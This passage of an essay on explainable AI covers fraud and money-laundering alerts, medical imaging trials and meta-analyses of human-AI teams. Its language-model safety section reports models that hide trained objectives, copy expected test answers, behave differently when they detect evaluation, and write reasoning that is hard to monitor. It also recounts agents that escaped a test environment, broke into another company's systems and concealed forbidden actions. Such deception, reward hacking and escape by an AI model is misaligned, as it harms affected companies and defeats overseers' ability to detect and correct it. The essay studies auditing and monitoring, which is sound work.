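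### Different needs in one bank

Fraud analysts are only one audience for a model that monitors payments. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) studies a European bank introducing a model to help detect money laundering. Gerlings followed the project from inside and conducted 23 interviews with people connected to it.

The bank screens transactions with 70 to 100 fixed rules, and across the industry more than 90 per cent of the alerts from such rules are false. The model gives some of these alerts a risk score from 1 to 100. The bank tried using the model in two ways. In one, the model closed the alerts with the lowest scores, which reduced investigators' workload by about 20 per cent. In the other, investigators and the managers who plan their work could see the scores, but the model closed no alerts.

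| Person | What they need if the model closes alerts | What they need if people see the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Little, unless a closed alert becomes relevant to a later case | Why an alert has a high or low score |
| Capacity planner | How many alerts the model closed under each rule, and why | What the scores mean, to decide which alerts come first |
| Auditor or regulator | Why the model closed a particular alert | How the model works in general |
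| Developer or validator | Errors, changes in the data and detailed analyses of the model | Much the same, but investigators now answer for each decision |

Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that the people responsible for a decision are the ones who need an explanation. The developers were responsible for the alerts that the model closed, and a data scientist said the bank wanted the model to be "completely invisible to investigators". Investigators had said they would like to understand the model better, but they didn't need to understand it to handle the remaining alerts.

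The auditors' need is harder to meet. An investigator who closes an alert writes a comment explaining why, but the model outputs only a score. One data scientist doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model closed some alerts and not others. The developers could produce feature attributions, but an auditor checking whether the bank was right to ignore a transfer needs reasons that refer to the customer and the bank's rules.

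Some investigators who could see the scores worried that the scores would bias them. One said that a high-priority label "influences me quite a bit". Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or adding an explanation, perhaps from LIME. The fraud experiments give reason to doubt that LIME would help. Hiding the score would be simpler, and planners could still use it to put the riskiest alerts first. But investigators might lose some of the speed that the fraud analysts gained from seeing it. The interviews can't settle this, because they record what people said about the two arrangements, not how well they investigated under each.

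### Newer systems

More recent work has mostly changed the form of the explanation. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at the Singapore bank OCBC for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A language model receives the ten largest SHAP values for each flagged customer and turns them into a short summary of the warning signs. It is instructed not to mention any other inputs, so analysts get the attribution in a more readable form but no new kind of evidence.

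Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed 61 per cent of 211 alerts a month, or about 129 mules. With the new system they confirmed 89 per cent of 302, or about 269. This is a large practical improvement, but the bank replaced its detection method when it introduced the explanations, and better detection could account for all of it. The confirmation rate also depends on the analysts' own verdicts. If a fluent explanation persuaded them to wrongly confirm a doubtful case, the rate would still rise.

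The analysts said the accounts made alerts easier to handle than charts of SHAP values did. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals likewise preferred explanations that connected the evidence in a path over lists of separate features. They found it tiring to work out a suspect's intentions from a list. Both results are opinions, though, and the fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations that did not improve their decisions.

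OCBC could test whether its explanations improve analysts' decisions by leaving them out for a random selection of alerts and comparing the decisions with later police orders to seize funds, which the bank already uses to train its model. Fewer analysts and more auditors may soon need such explanations. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes that AI agents investigate cases and that a policy determine which ones the system resolves automatically and which go to a person. Someone would still need to be able to check why the system closed the cases that no person reviewed.

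## Evaluating the safety of a language model

A language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write answers and computer code. People who evaluate its safety have to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, whereas a retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. A model can pass every test and still cause harm in use, because the tests may have left out the situation that mattered or the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

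The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluators, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies as things that good monitoring can detect. Most of the people these failures could hurt have no say in whether a company releases a model. That is a reason to make detection one purpose of explanation in this domain, even where no law requires it.

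| Person | Decision | What they have to infer | Explanation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change in the model or its training | What causes a fault, and whether a change would remove it without causing others | The mechanism or training examples behind the fault |
| Evaluator | Release the model, restrict it or hold it back | Whether it will behave the same outside the test, and whether it pursues an aim nobody intended | What its behaviour depends on, including signs that it is in a test |
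| Outside reviewer | Accept or dispute the company's safety claims | Whether the evidence supports the claims, and what the company didn't check | The methods, their error rates, and enough access to repeat the tests |

Suppose a developer notices that a model sometimes passes a programming test by copying the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. To stop this, the developer may only need to find the training examples that rewarded it. An evaluator needs to know whether the copying is limited to programming tasks or is part of a general tendency to get good scores by any means. Such a tendency would be an unintended aim, meaning a result that the model's behaviour keeps producing in many different situations. A reviewer has to judge whether the company searched widely enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

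### Looking inside the model

A large language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers set by training. When the model processes a text, it uses the parameters to calculate further numbers, called activations, in one layer after another until it produces its next word. Anyone who has the model can look at all these numbers, but they are meaningless to a human reader. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what they do. Unlike feature attribution, it concerns what happens between the input and the output.

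Researchers often look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something people can recognise, and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out one step of the computation. They test their ideas by intervening on the model. For example, if they think a pattern represents French, they can suppress it and see whether the model stops writing in French but still answers correctly in English.

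Individual neurons, the smallest units of the network, have often been hard to label. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can then try to label the features instead of the neurons.

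### The case for explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires mechanistic interpretability. They describe most of XAI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a context, such as using counterfactuals to explain refused loans. They agree that this works for some purposes. But people responsible for safety have to anticipate what a system will do in contexts that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook argue that this requires understanding the system's functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they work together.

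Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the model's internal structure found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images. Kästner and Crook point out that the same weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

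Testers could also have discovered this by sticking labels on objects, if they had thought of it. Knowing about the neurons helps because it suggests which tests to run, and evaluators can't try every possible input.

To show that such explanations are possible, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron and found a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves. They traced the connections back to the input and found that earlier neurons detect simple lines, which later ones combine into curves. This method can be described in a few sentences, although the circuit that carries it out has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers then tested the neurons on artificial images to rule out that they detected particular curved objects. Finally, they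 set the parameters of a new network by hand to follow the same method, and it responded to images much as the original did.

This is strong evidence that the explanation of the curve detectors is right. But the explanation covers only part of the first five layers of an image model, and detecting curves is far simpler than anything an evaluator of language models worries about. Kästner and Crook present it as a proof of principle.

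Kästner and Crook also reply to critics who think that large models are too complex to explain. They argue that researchers look for patterns that recur many times, and don't have to examine every parameter. Other critics doubt that people have the right concepts, but Kästner and Crook answer that scientists regularly invent new ones. Another objection is that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have complete access to an AI system and can perform any experiment on it. They consider the division of neural networks into parts with separate functions a matter of degree that only research can settle. They concede that researchers who know a system's mechanism still won't be able to predict its effects on society precisely.

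The remaining objection, and the most serious one for release decisions, is that companies develop new models faster than researchers can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook expect that findings about one language model will often carry over to the next. They add that a requirement that takes time to meet could be useful, because it would give politicians and the public time to respond before a risky system spreads. This is an argument for delaying releases until an explanation exists, and competing companies are unlikely to accept such a delay voluntarily.

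Kästner and Crook criticise matching explanations to contexts, but their argument is best understood as a claim about what one domain needs, not as a rejection of domain-specific theories. They accept that explanations depend on people's interests, and that explaining a whole system may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high. An applicant refused by a bank doesn't have to know how the bank's model works as a whole, but someone who has to vouch for a model's behaviour everywhere might.

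### Judging an explanation by its use

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by how far it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight from interpretability. This resembles the value of information, which is zero when the information doesn't change the decision.

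Orgad and her co-authors rate research on how precisely it specifies an action and on how well it shows that the action works. The research should also compare the action with simpler methods. For instance, researchers who adjust a model's activations to make it refuse dangerous requests should check whether a well-written instruction would work as well. Orgad's team cites a benchmark in which instructions and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

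By this standard, a partial explanation can succeed fully. If a developer finds the training examples that taught a model to copy test answers, removes them, and the copying stops, the developer doesn't need to explain the rest of the model. A perfect explanation of the whole model would have little practical value if it changed nobody's decision, although Orgad and colleagues still want researchers to do exploratory work with no foreseeable use.

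The two positions differ most for developers, who can often manage with a partial explanation, and less for evaluators. An evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous mechanism by finding it, but showing that it has none requires accounting for everything the model might do, which is the kind of explanation Kästner and Crook want. Orgad and colleagues agree that regulators would need credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent, and describe this problem as largely unsolved even when anyone can inspect the model. The case for explaining the whole system is therefore strongest for ruling out dangerous mechanisms, where researchers have the least to offer so far.

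### Searching for hidden behaviour

One way to test explanations meant for evaluators is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model trained to exploit errors in how developers score its answers and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams investigating the model discovered the objective. This shows that auditors can uncover an aim that a model does not admit to, but four teams are too few to establish which tools helped them succeed. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

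In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers also trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour.

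The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | What the tool examines | Success rate |
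|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | Behaviour | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model's answers must follow | Behaviour | 51.6% |
| Summaries of standard automated tests | Behaviour | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | Inside of the model | 22.3% |

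Another language model wrote the prompts for the three most successful tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

The five tools that examine the inside of the model, including sparse autoencoders, helped in some cases. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against admitting it. On models with the more thorough training, they lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

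The internal tools helped the agent with some models but not others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 times with each of two tools that examine only behaviour. Another model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this.

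Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. For a model that copied test answers into its programs, the sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting the activations towards honesty was counterproductive, because models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. Similarly, accurate information about a model did not lead the fraud analysts to better decisions. Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might make better use of the tools.

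Their results may not apply to models with unplanned faults. A fault that developers deliberately add with a small amount of extra training may be easier to find than one that arises gradually. It is also unclear whether human auditors would benefit from the same tools as the agent.

### What a clean result is worth

An evaluator often has to decide what to do when an investigation finds nothing. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that such investigations can demonstrate misalignment (aims that differ from what people intended) but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

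How little depends on the success rate. Suppose that one in ten models of a certain kind has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds 58 per cent of these aims and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim is

> (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5 per cent.

Audits of the hardest type of model to audit in AuditBench succeeded only 22 per cent of the time on average. An audit that weak would lower the probability from 10 per cent to 8 per cent.

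Suppose also that releasing a model with a hidden aim does 20 times as much harm as holding back a sound one. Evaluators should then release a model only if the probability of a hidden aim is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Only the stronger audit could justify a release. If releasing a bad model did 50 times as much harm, the limit would be about 2 per cent, and evaluators should hold the model back whatever either audit found.

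Evaluators of a real model don't know how often their audit would succeed, because nobody planted the model's faults. AuditBench also suggests that the success rate varies greatly with the model's training. Auditors who report only that they found no hidden aim therefore omit the most important number, their method's success rate. A theory for this domain should require auditors to report how often their method finds faults that others have planted in comparable models.

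### From complete explanation to nearer uses

Anthropic has one of the best-known interpretability teams, and for years its main goal was to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

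Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or programs can read it for signs of trouble. Evaluators may lose this source of evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also increasingly have to investigate what led to a particular incident, because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

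Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve, but that translating activations into ordinary language has gone better. Anthropic already uses these translations for some of its monitoring, but the team does not yet trust them enough to make them its main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method of translating a model's activations into text. It uses two copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations.

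Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered it was being evaluated, although it never mentioned this in its written output. Evaluators need this information to infer whether the model will behave the same outside the test. Because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents with these descriptions were better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

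*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved, a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Both teams are now closer to Orgad and colleagues' standard than to the programme that Kästner and Crook recommended in 2024.

Some researchers are still hopeful about complete explanation. Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons. InceptionV1's last layer seemed almost impossible to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis,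 that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could study networks without first training a sparse autoencoder. They would still have to work out how millions of understandable neurons combine to produce an aim, and evaluators have to make their decisions in the meantime.

### Models' explanations of themselves

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a July position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), discusses such self-explanations, including both the reasons a model gives for an answer and the reasoning it writes out beforehand. The paper distinguishes plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness. Self-explanations are usually plausible, partly because developers train models to write coherent,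 helpful text. Studies have found that they often persuade people even when the model's answer is wrong.

Herrewijnen and her co-authors give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A model produces its explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer it is supposed to explain. Models also tend to agree with their users and to invent facts, and they may do both in an explanation.

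In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that models can report on a small part of their internal processing and also use that part for flexible reasoning. Much more of their processing is automatic and lies outside that part. A model's explanation of its own answer might therefore be accurate about some steps but omit whatever else influenced the answer.

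Testing faithfulness is difficult. Researchers often delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. For example, if a model classifies a film review as negative and cites the word "dull", but gives the same answer without that word, the explanation looks unfaithful. If the answer does change, the deleted word still may not be the reason, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and removing even a comma can affect the result. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating each test many times and comparing the results with those from deleting irrelevant words.

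Whether an unfaithful explanation does harm depends on its purpose. The AuditBench model that favours Russian interests might recommend lifting a trade restriction and explain that this would lower energy prices. An economist can check the claim about prices without knowing why the model made it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations in this way, as arguments for people to assess. But the same explanation would mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether the model has a hidden loyalty, even if the claim about prices is correct, because it omits the bias that influenced the recommendation.

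Developers looking for the cause of a fault also need faithful explanations, or they may change the wrong thing. They can treat a self-explanation as a hypothesis to test before relying on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using self-explanations to audit and debug systems that make decisions on their own, but recommend additional safeguards when the stakes are high.

Reasoning that a model writes out before acting can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that monitoring misses some cases and may stop working as developers change their methods. A monitor has good reason to alert someone if a model writes that it will copy the expected answers and then does so, but an evaluator learns much less from reasoning that contains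 nothing suspicious.

### What outside reviewers can check

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later estimated that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time.

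Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. These told them a good deal about what the agents had done and the reasons the agents had written down. But the investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun it with one detail changed. For example, they could not test whether the agents would have done the same if their instructions had explicitly ruled out real companies' systems.

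Orgad and colleagues write that auditors and policymakers need "system-level summaries" from interpretability. But reviewers checking a company's claims can't rely only on a summary that the company wrote. Most mechanistic interpretability methods also require the model's parameters and activations, which companies usually keep secret.

In the Austrian credit case, the credit agency could show its disputed information to a court or regulator without publishing it. An AI company could similarly keep its information confidential while letting reviewers run tests and inspect activations on its premises. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to keep the model available for the investigation as well as permit access to it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

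## Do findings carry over between domains?

Domain-specific theories make sense only if some findings carry over between domains and others don't. Lending and intensive care would not need separate theories if explanations worked much the same way everywhere, but few researchers have the resources to start from scratch in each domain. The five cases can't settle whether findings carry over, because they differ in audience, method and measure all at once. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, allow a broader comparison.

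### What pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

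Neither explanations from the AI nor the type of participant made a significant difference to either result. The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The type of task also mattered, since combinations lost performance when people had to choose between fixed options but not when they had to create something.

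One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. On bird photographs, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The same difference could appear within a single task, for example between a specialist and a junior doctor on the same ward.

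The researchers coded 11 features, but domain was not one of them, so their analysis can't show whether explanations help more in medicine than in lending. Chance accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in their data on how combinations compared with the better of the two alone. With so much real variation, an average effect of zero could mean that explanations do nothing anywhere, or that they help in some settings and do harm in others.

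Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found signs of such opposite effects in the same studies. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback they did worse (g = −0.31). The positive estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and no experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the results.

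If feedback does make explanations useful, that is a general rule, but in some domains feedback comes late or never. A retailer eventually learns which payments were fraudulent. Doctors who predict recovery from coma have to wait a year to learn whether they were right, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the overall pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), and it helped workers hired through crowdsourcing sites less than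 other participants. The agents also recorded each task's domain, but Vaccaro and colleagues discuss only differences related to the task, the participants and how they worked with the AI.

The result for explanations is weaker than it looks because it comes from comparing experiments that had explanations with other experiments that didn't, which may also have used different models or easier tasks. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made.

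A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues compared AI advice with and without explanations and found that explanations based on features or rules often added nothing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models, which made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

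Pooling also leaves out most of the purposes in the credit case. The 2024 analysis included only tasks that an AI could do alone. Contesting a refused loan is not such a task, so more experiments of this kind would not show which explanations help applicants contest a refusal.

### Trials in medical imaging

Researchers have run enough trials in medical imaging to check whether findings carry over even within one field. The best-known is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

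Each clinician was due to assess two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, but this difference of about two points could easily be due to chance (95 per cent interval −2.7 to 7.2).

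The explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The same sort of evidence exposed the watermark in the horse photographs. But a developer looking at those photographs is checking the model, while a clinician is trying to diagnose a patient and may never ask whether the model is sound. A method that works well for finding faults in a model can therefore fail to protect the people who use the model.

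Later trials in other specialties had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, including one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a trial with 76 dermatologists.

| Clinicians | Task | Accuracy with predictions only | Accuracy with predictions and explanations |
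|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians | Respiratory failure, standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians | Respiratory failure, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | Brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Dermatologists | Melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Only the dermatologists' improvement was clearly more than chance (p = 0.013), and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. In another study in the review, 45 emergency doctors used a model with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

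In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) investigated why results vary. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to assess chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The explanations were short texts, saliency maps or both. Three radiologists separately rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

Text explanations alone made participants rely too much on the AI, and adding a saliency map reduced this overreliance. Medically correct explanations helped when the AI's advice was right, but made participants more likely to accept wrong advice. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation misled participants into agreeing. In another, a poor explanation helped them notice that the AI was wrong. We therefore can't predict an explanation's effect from its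 quality without also knowing how often the model is right.

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding found that explanations improved it, and 24 of 33 found that they increased trust. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those had good results. Most of the evidence is weak, since 33 of the 51 studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

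The harms of explanations seem to carry over between domains better than the benefits. Fluent text increased reliance on wrong advice in both the X-ray study and the language model experiment, and the fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions. Gains in accuracy vary even between two groups of doctors looking at images. Designers in a new domain should therefore expect over-reliance until a test shows otherwise, and should not assume that an improvement found elsewhere will recur.

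### The verification hypothesis

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) offer a simpler account of these mixed results, one that does not mention domains. They argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the AI's answer is correct.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI states only that there is a way through, a person would need a long time to check this. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and know within seconds whether it works. They can then accept the good answers and spend time only on the bad ones, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

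The form of an explanation matters less than whether readers can use it to check the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopaedia sentence that gives his birthplace, a reader who trusts the encyclopaedia can confirm the answer. But if an AI labels a film review positive and highlights some praise in it, the reader can't confirm the label from the praise alone, because the reviewer may call the film terrible in the next paragraph.

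Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and in none of these could the explanations be credited with making the person and the AI together do better than either alone. These 24 include results on lending, pretrial detention and house prices, as well as the first fraud experiment and the sepsis treatment study described earlier. In the other five, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone every time.

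There are reasons for caution, however. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The sepsis treatment study could not have shown a success, because nobody knew the right treatments. All five successes involved mazes or questions with definite answers, such as trivia and reading comprehension, so there is little evidence for the hypothesis from professional work. Fok and Weld expect verification to be rare in such work, partly because many decisions concern future events that nobody can check yet.

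A reanalysis by Hullman and colleagues suggests that whether explanations help depends on more than whether they allow verification. In a study of deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In a study of sentiment classification, explanations hardly helped because they contained little relevant information that people lacked. Fok and Weld hold that explanations don't allow verification in either kind of task, so their hypothesis doesn't account for this difference. However, they set a higher bar, because they ask whether people with AI also outperform the AI alone.

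One untested idea from the fraud case is to show analysts how often similar orders turned out to be fraudulent. The domain view and the verification hypothesis make different predictions about it. An analyst can't verify from this rate whether the present order is genuine, so Fok and Weld give no reason to expect better results than with the risk score alone. A theory built around the analyst's decision predicts smaller losses, because the rate helps the analyst judge whether declining the order pays. An experiment comparing analysts with and without the rate would test both predictions.

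The two views also differ on who should benefit from an explanation. If verification is all that matters, two groups who can check an answer equally well should gain equally from the same explanation, whatever their profession. On the domain view, their gains could still differ because one group has less time or has to justify its decisions to a regulator.

Fok and Weld limit the hypothesis to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice, and they expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing models. The hypothesis fits one part of the credit case, because Rosa can check the bank's data against her own records. It doesn't fit when she wants to know how to qualify next time, because there is no answer for her to check.

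Even where the hypothesis applies, someone has to find out what people can check. Fok and Weld accept that verification requires knowledge of the task. To check a path through a maze, for example, a person has to know what counts as a valid path. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient at once, but can't wait for a blood culture to confirm the alert. The hypothesis is the best candidate so far for a general law about how explanations affect decisions, but a domain theory would still have to supply the facts needed to apply it.

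### How wide is a domain?

The imaging trials also expose a weakness in the domain view. The domain could be medicine, medical imaging or chest X-rays, and the definition doesn't specify which. If dermatologists gain from explanations and emergency doctors don't, a defender can always divide the domain further, and a theory that can be adjusted to fit any result predicts nothing.

The purpose of an explanation can also differ more within one hospital than between two industries. A nurse sorting sepsis alerts and an analyst sorting suspicious payments both have to find a few true cases among many false alarms. Both need to know how often such alerts are right and whether a given alert reflects anything new. The relatives of a coma patient in the nurse's hospital need an entirely different kind of explanation.

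Perhaps, then, researchers should divide the subject by purpose, with one theory for sorting alerts, another for contesting decisions and another for auditing models. Freiesleben and König (2023) make a good argument for this in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, where they point out that the purposes of explanations generally conflict. In their example, an applicant who wants to succeed next time has no use for a counterfactual about age, but one who wants to contest the decision may need it because it could reveal discrimination.

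But purpose alone doesn't determine the answer either. The model for predicting recovery from coma uses the patient's age, which doctors have good reason to take into account. A counterfactual about age might therefore support a complaint against a lender but not one by a patient. The nurse and the analyst need the same kinds of fact, but they should act at very different probabilities because a missed case of sepsis can kill someone. The purpose helps identify which questions to ask, but the answers also depend on the harm errors can cause, the duties that apply and the checks available in that domain.

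Using both divisions creates many small theories. Five domains, four audiences and two purposes would make 40 combinations. If the explanations in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did recover 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, the researchers would have needed more than 2,000 clinicians to distinguish that effect from chance. Trials of that size are too expensive to run for all 40 combinations.

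It takes less work to assume that a theory holds in a similar setting until a prediction fails there. A hospital could use the retailer's approach to sorting alerts, predict that nurses who see how often past alerts were true will make fewer unnecessary calls, and run one small test. If the prediction fails, the reason for the failure shows where the theory stops applying. This approach also answers the objection that a theory's defenders can always divide a domain after a bad result, as long as they state the theory's scope before the test.

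Small theories are still hard to compare if each has its own measure of success. Hedges' g puts all results on one scale, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy. Researchers could instead measure the share of an explanation's ideal value that people obtain, which might be half for the card company's reviewers. They could calculate the same share for a diagnosis, but only after experts in that domain had set the payoffs.

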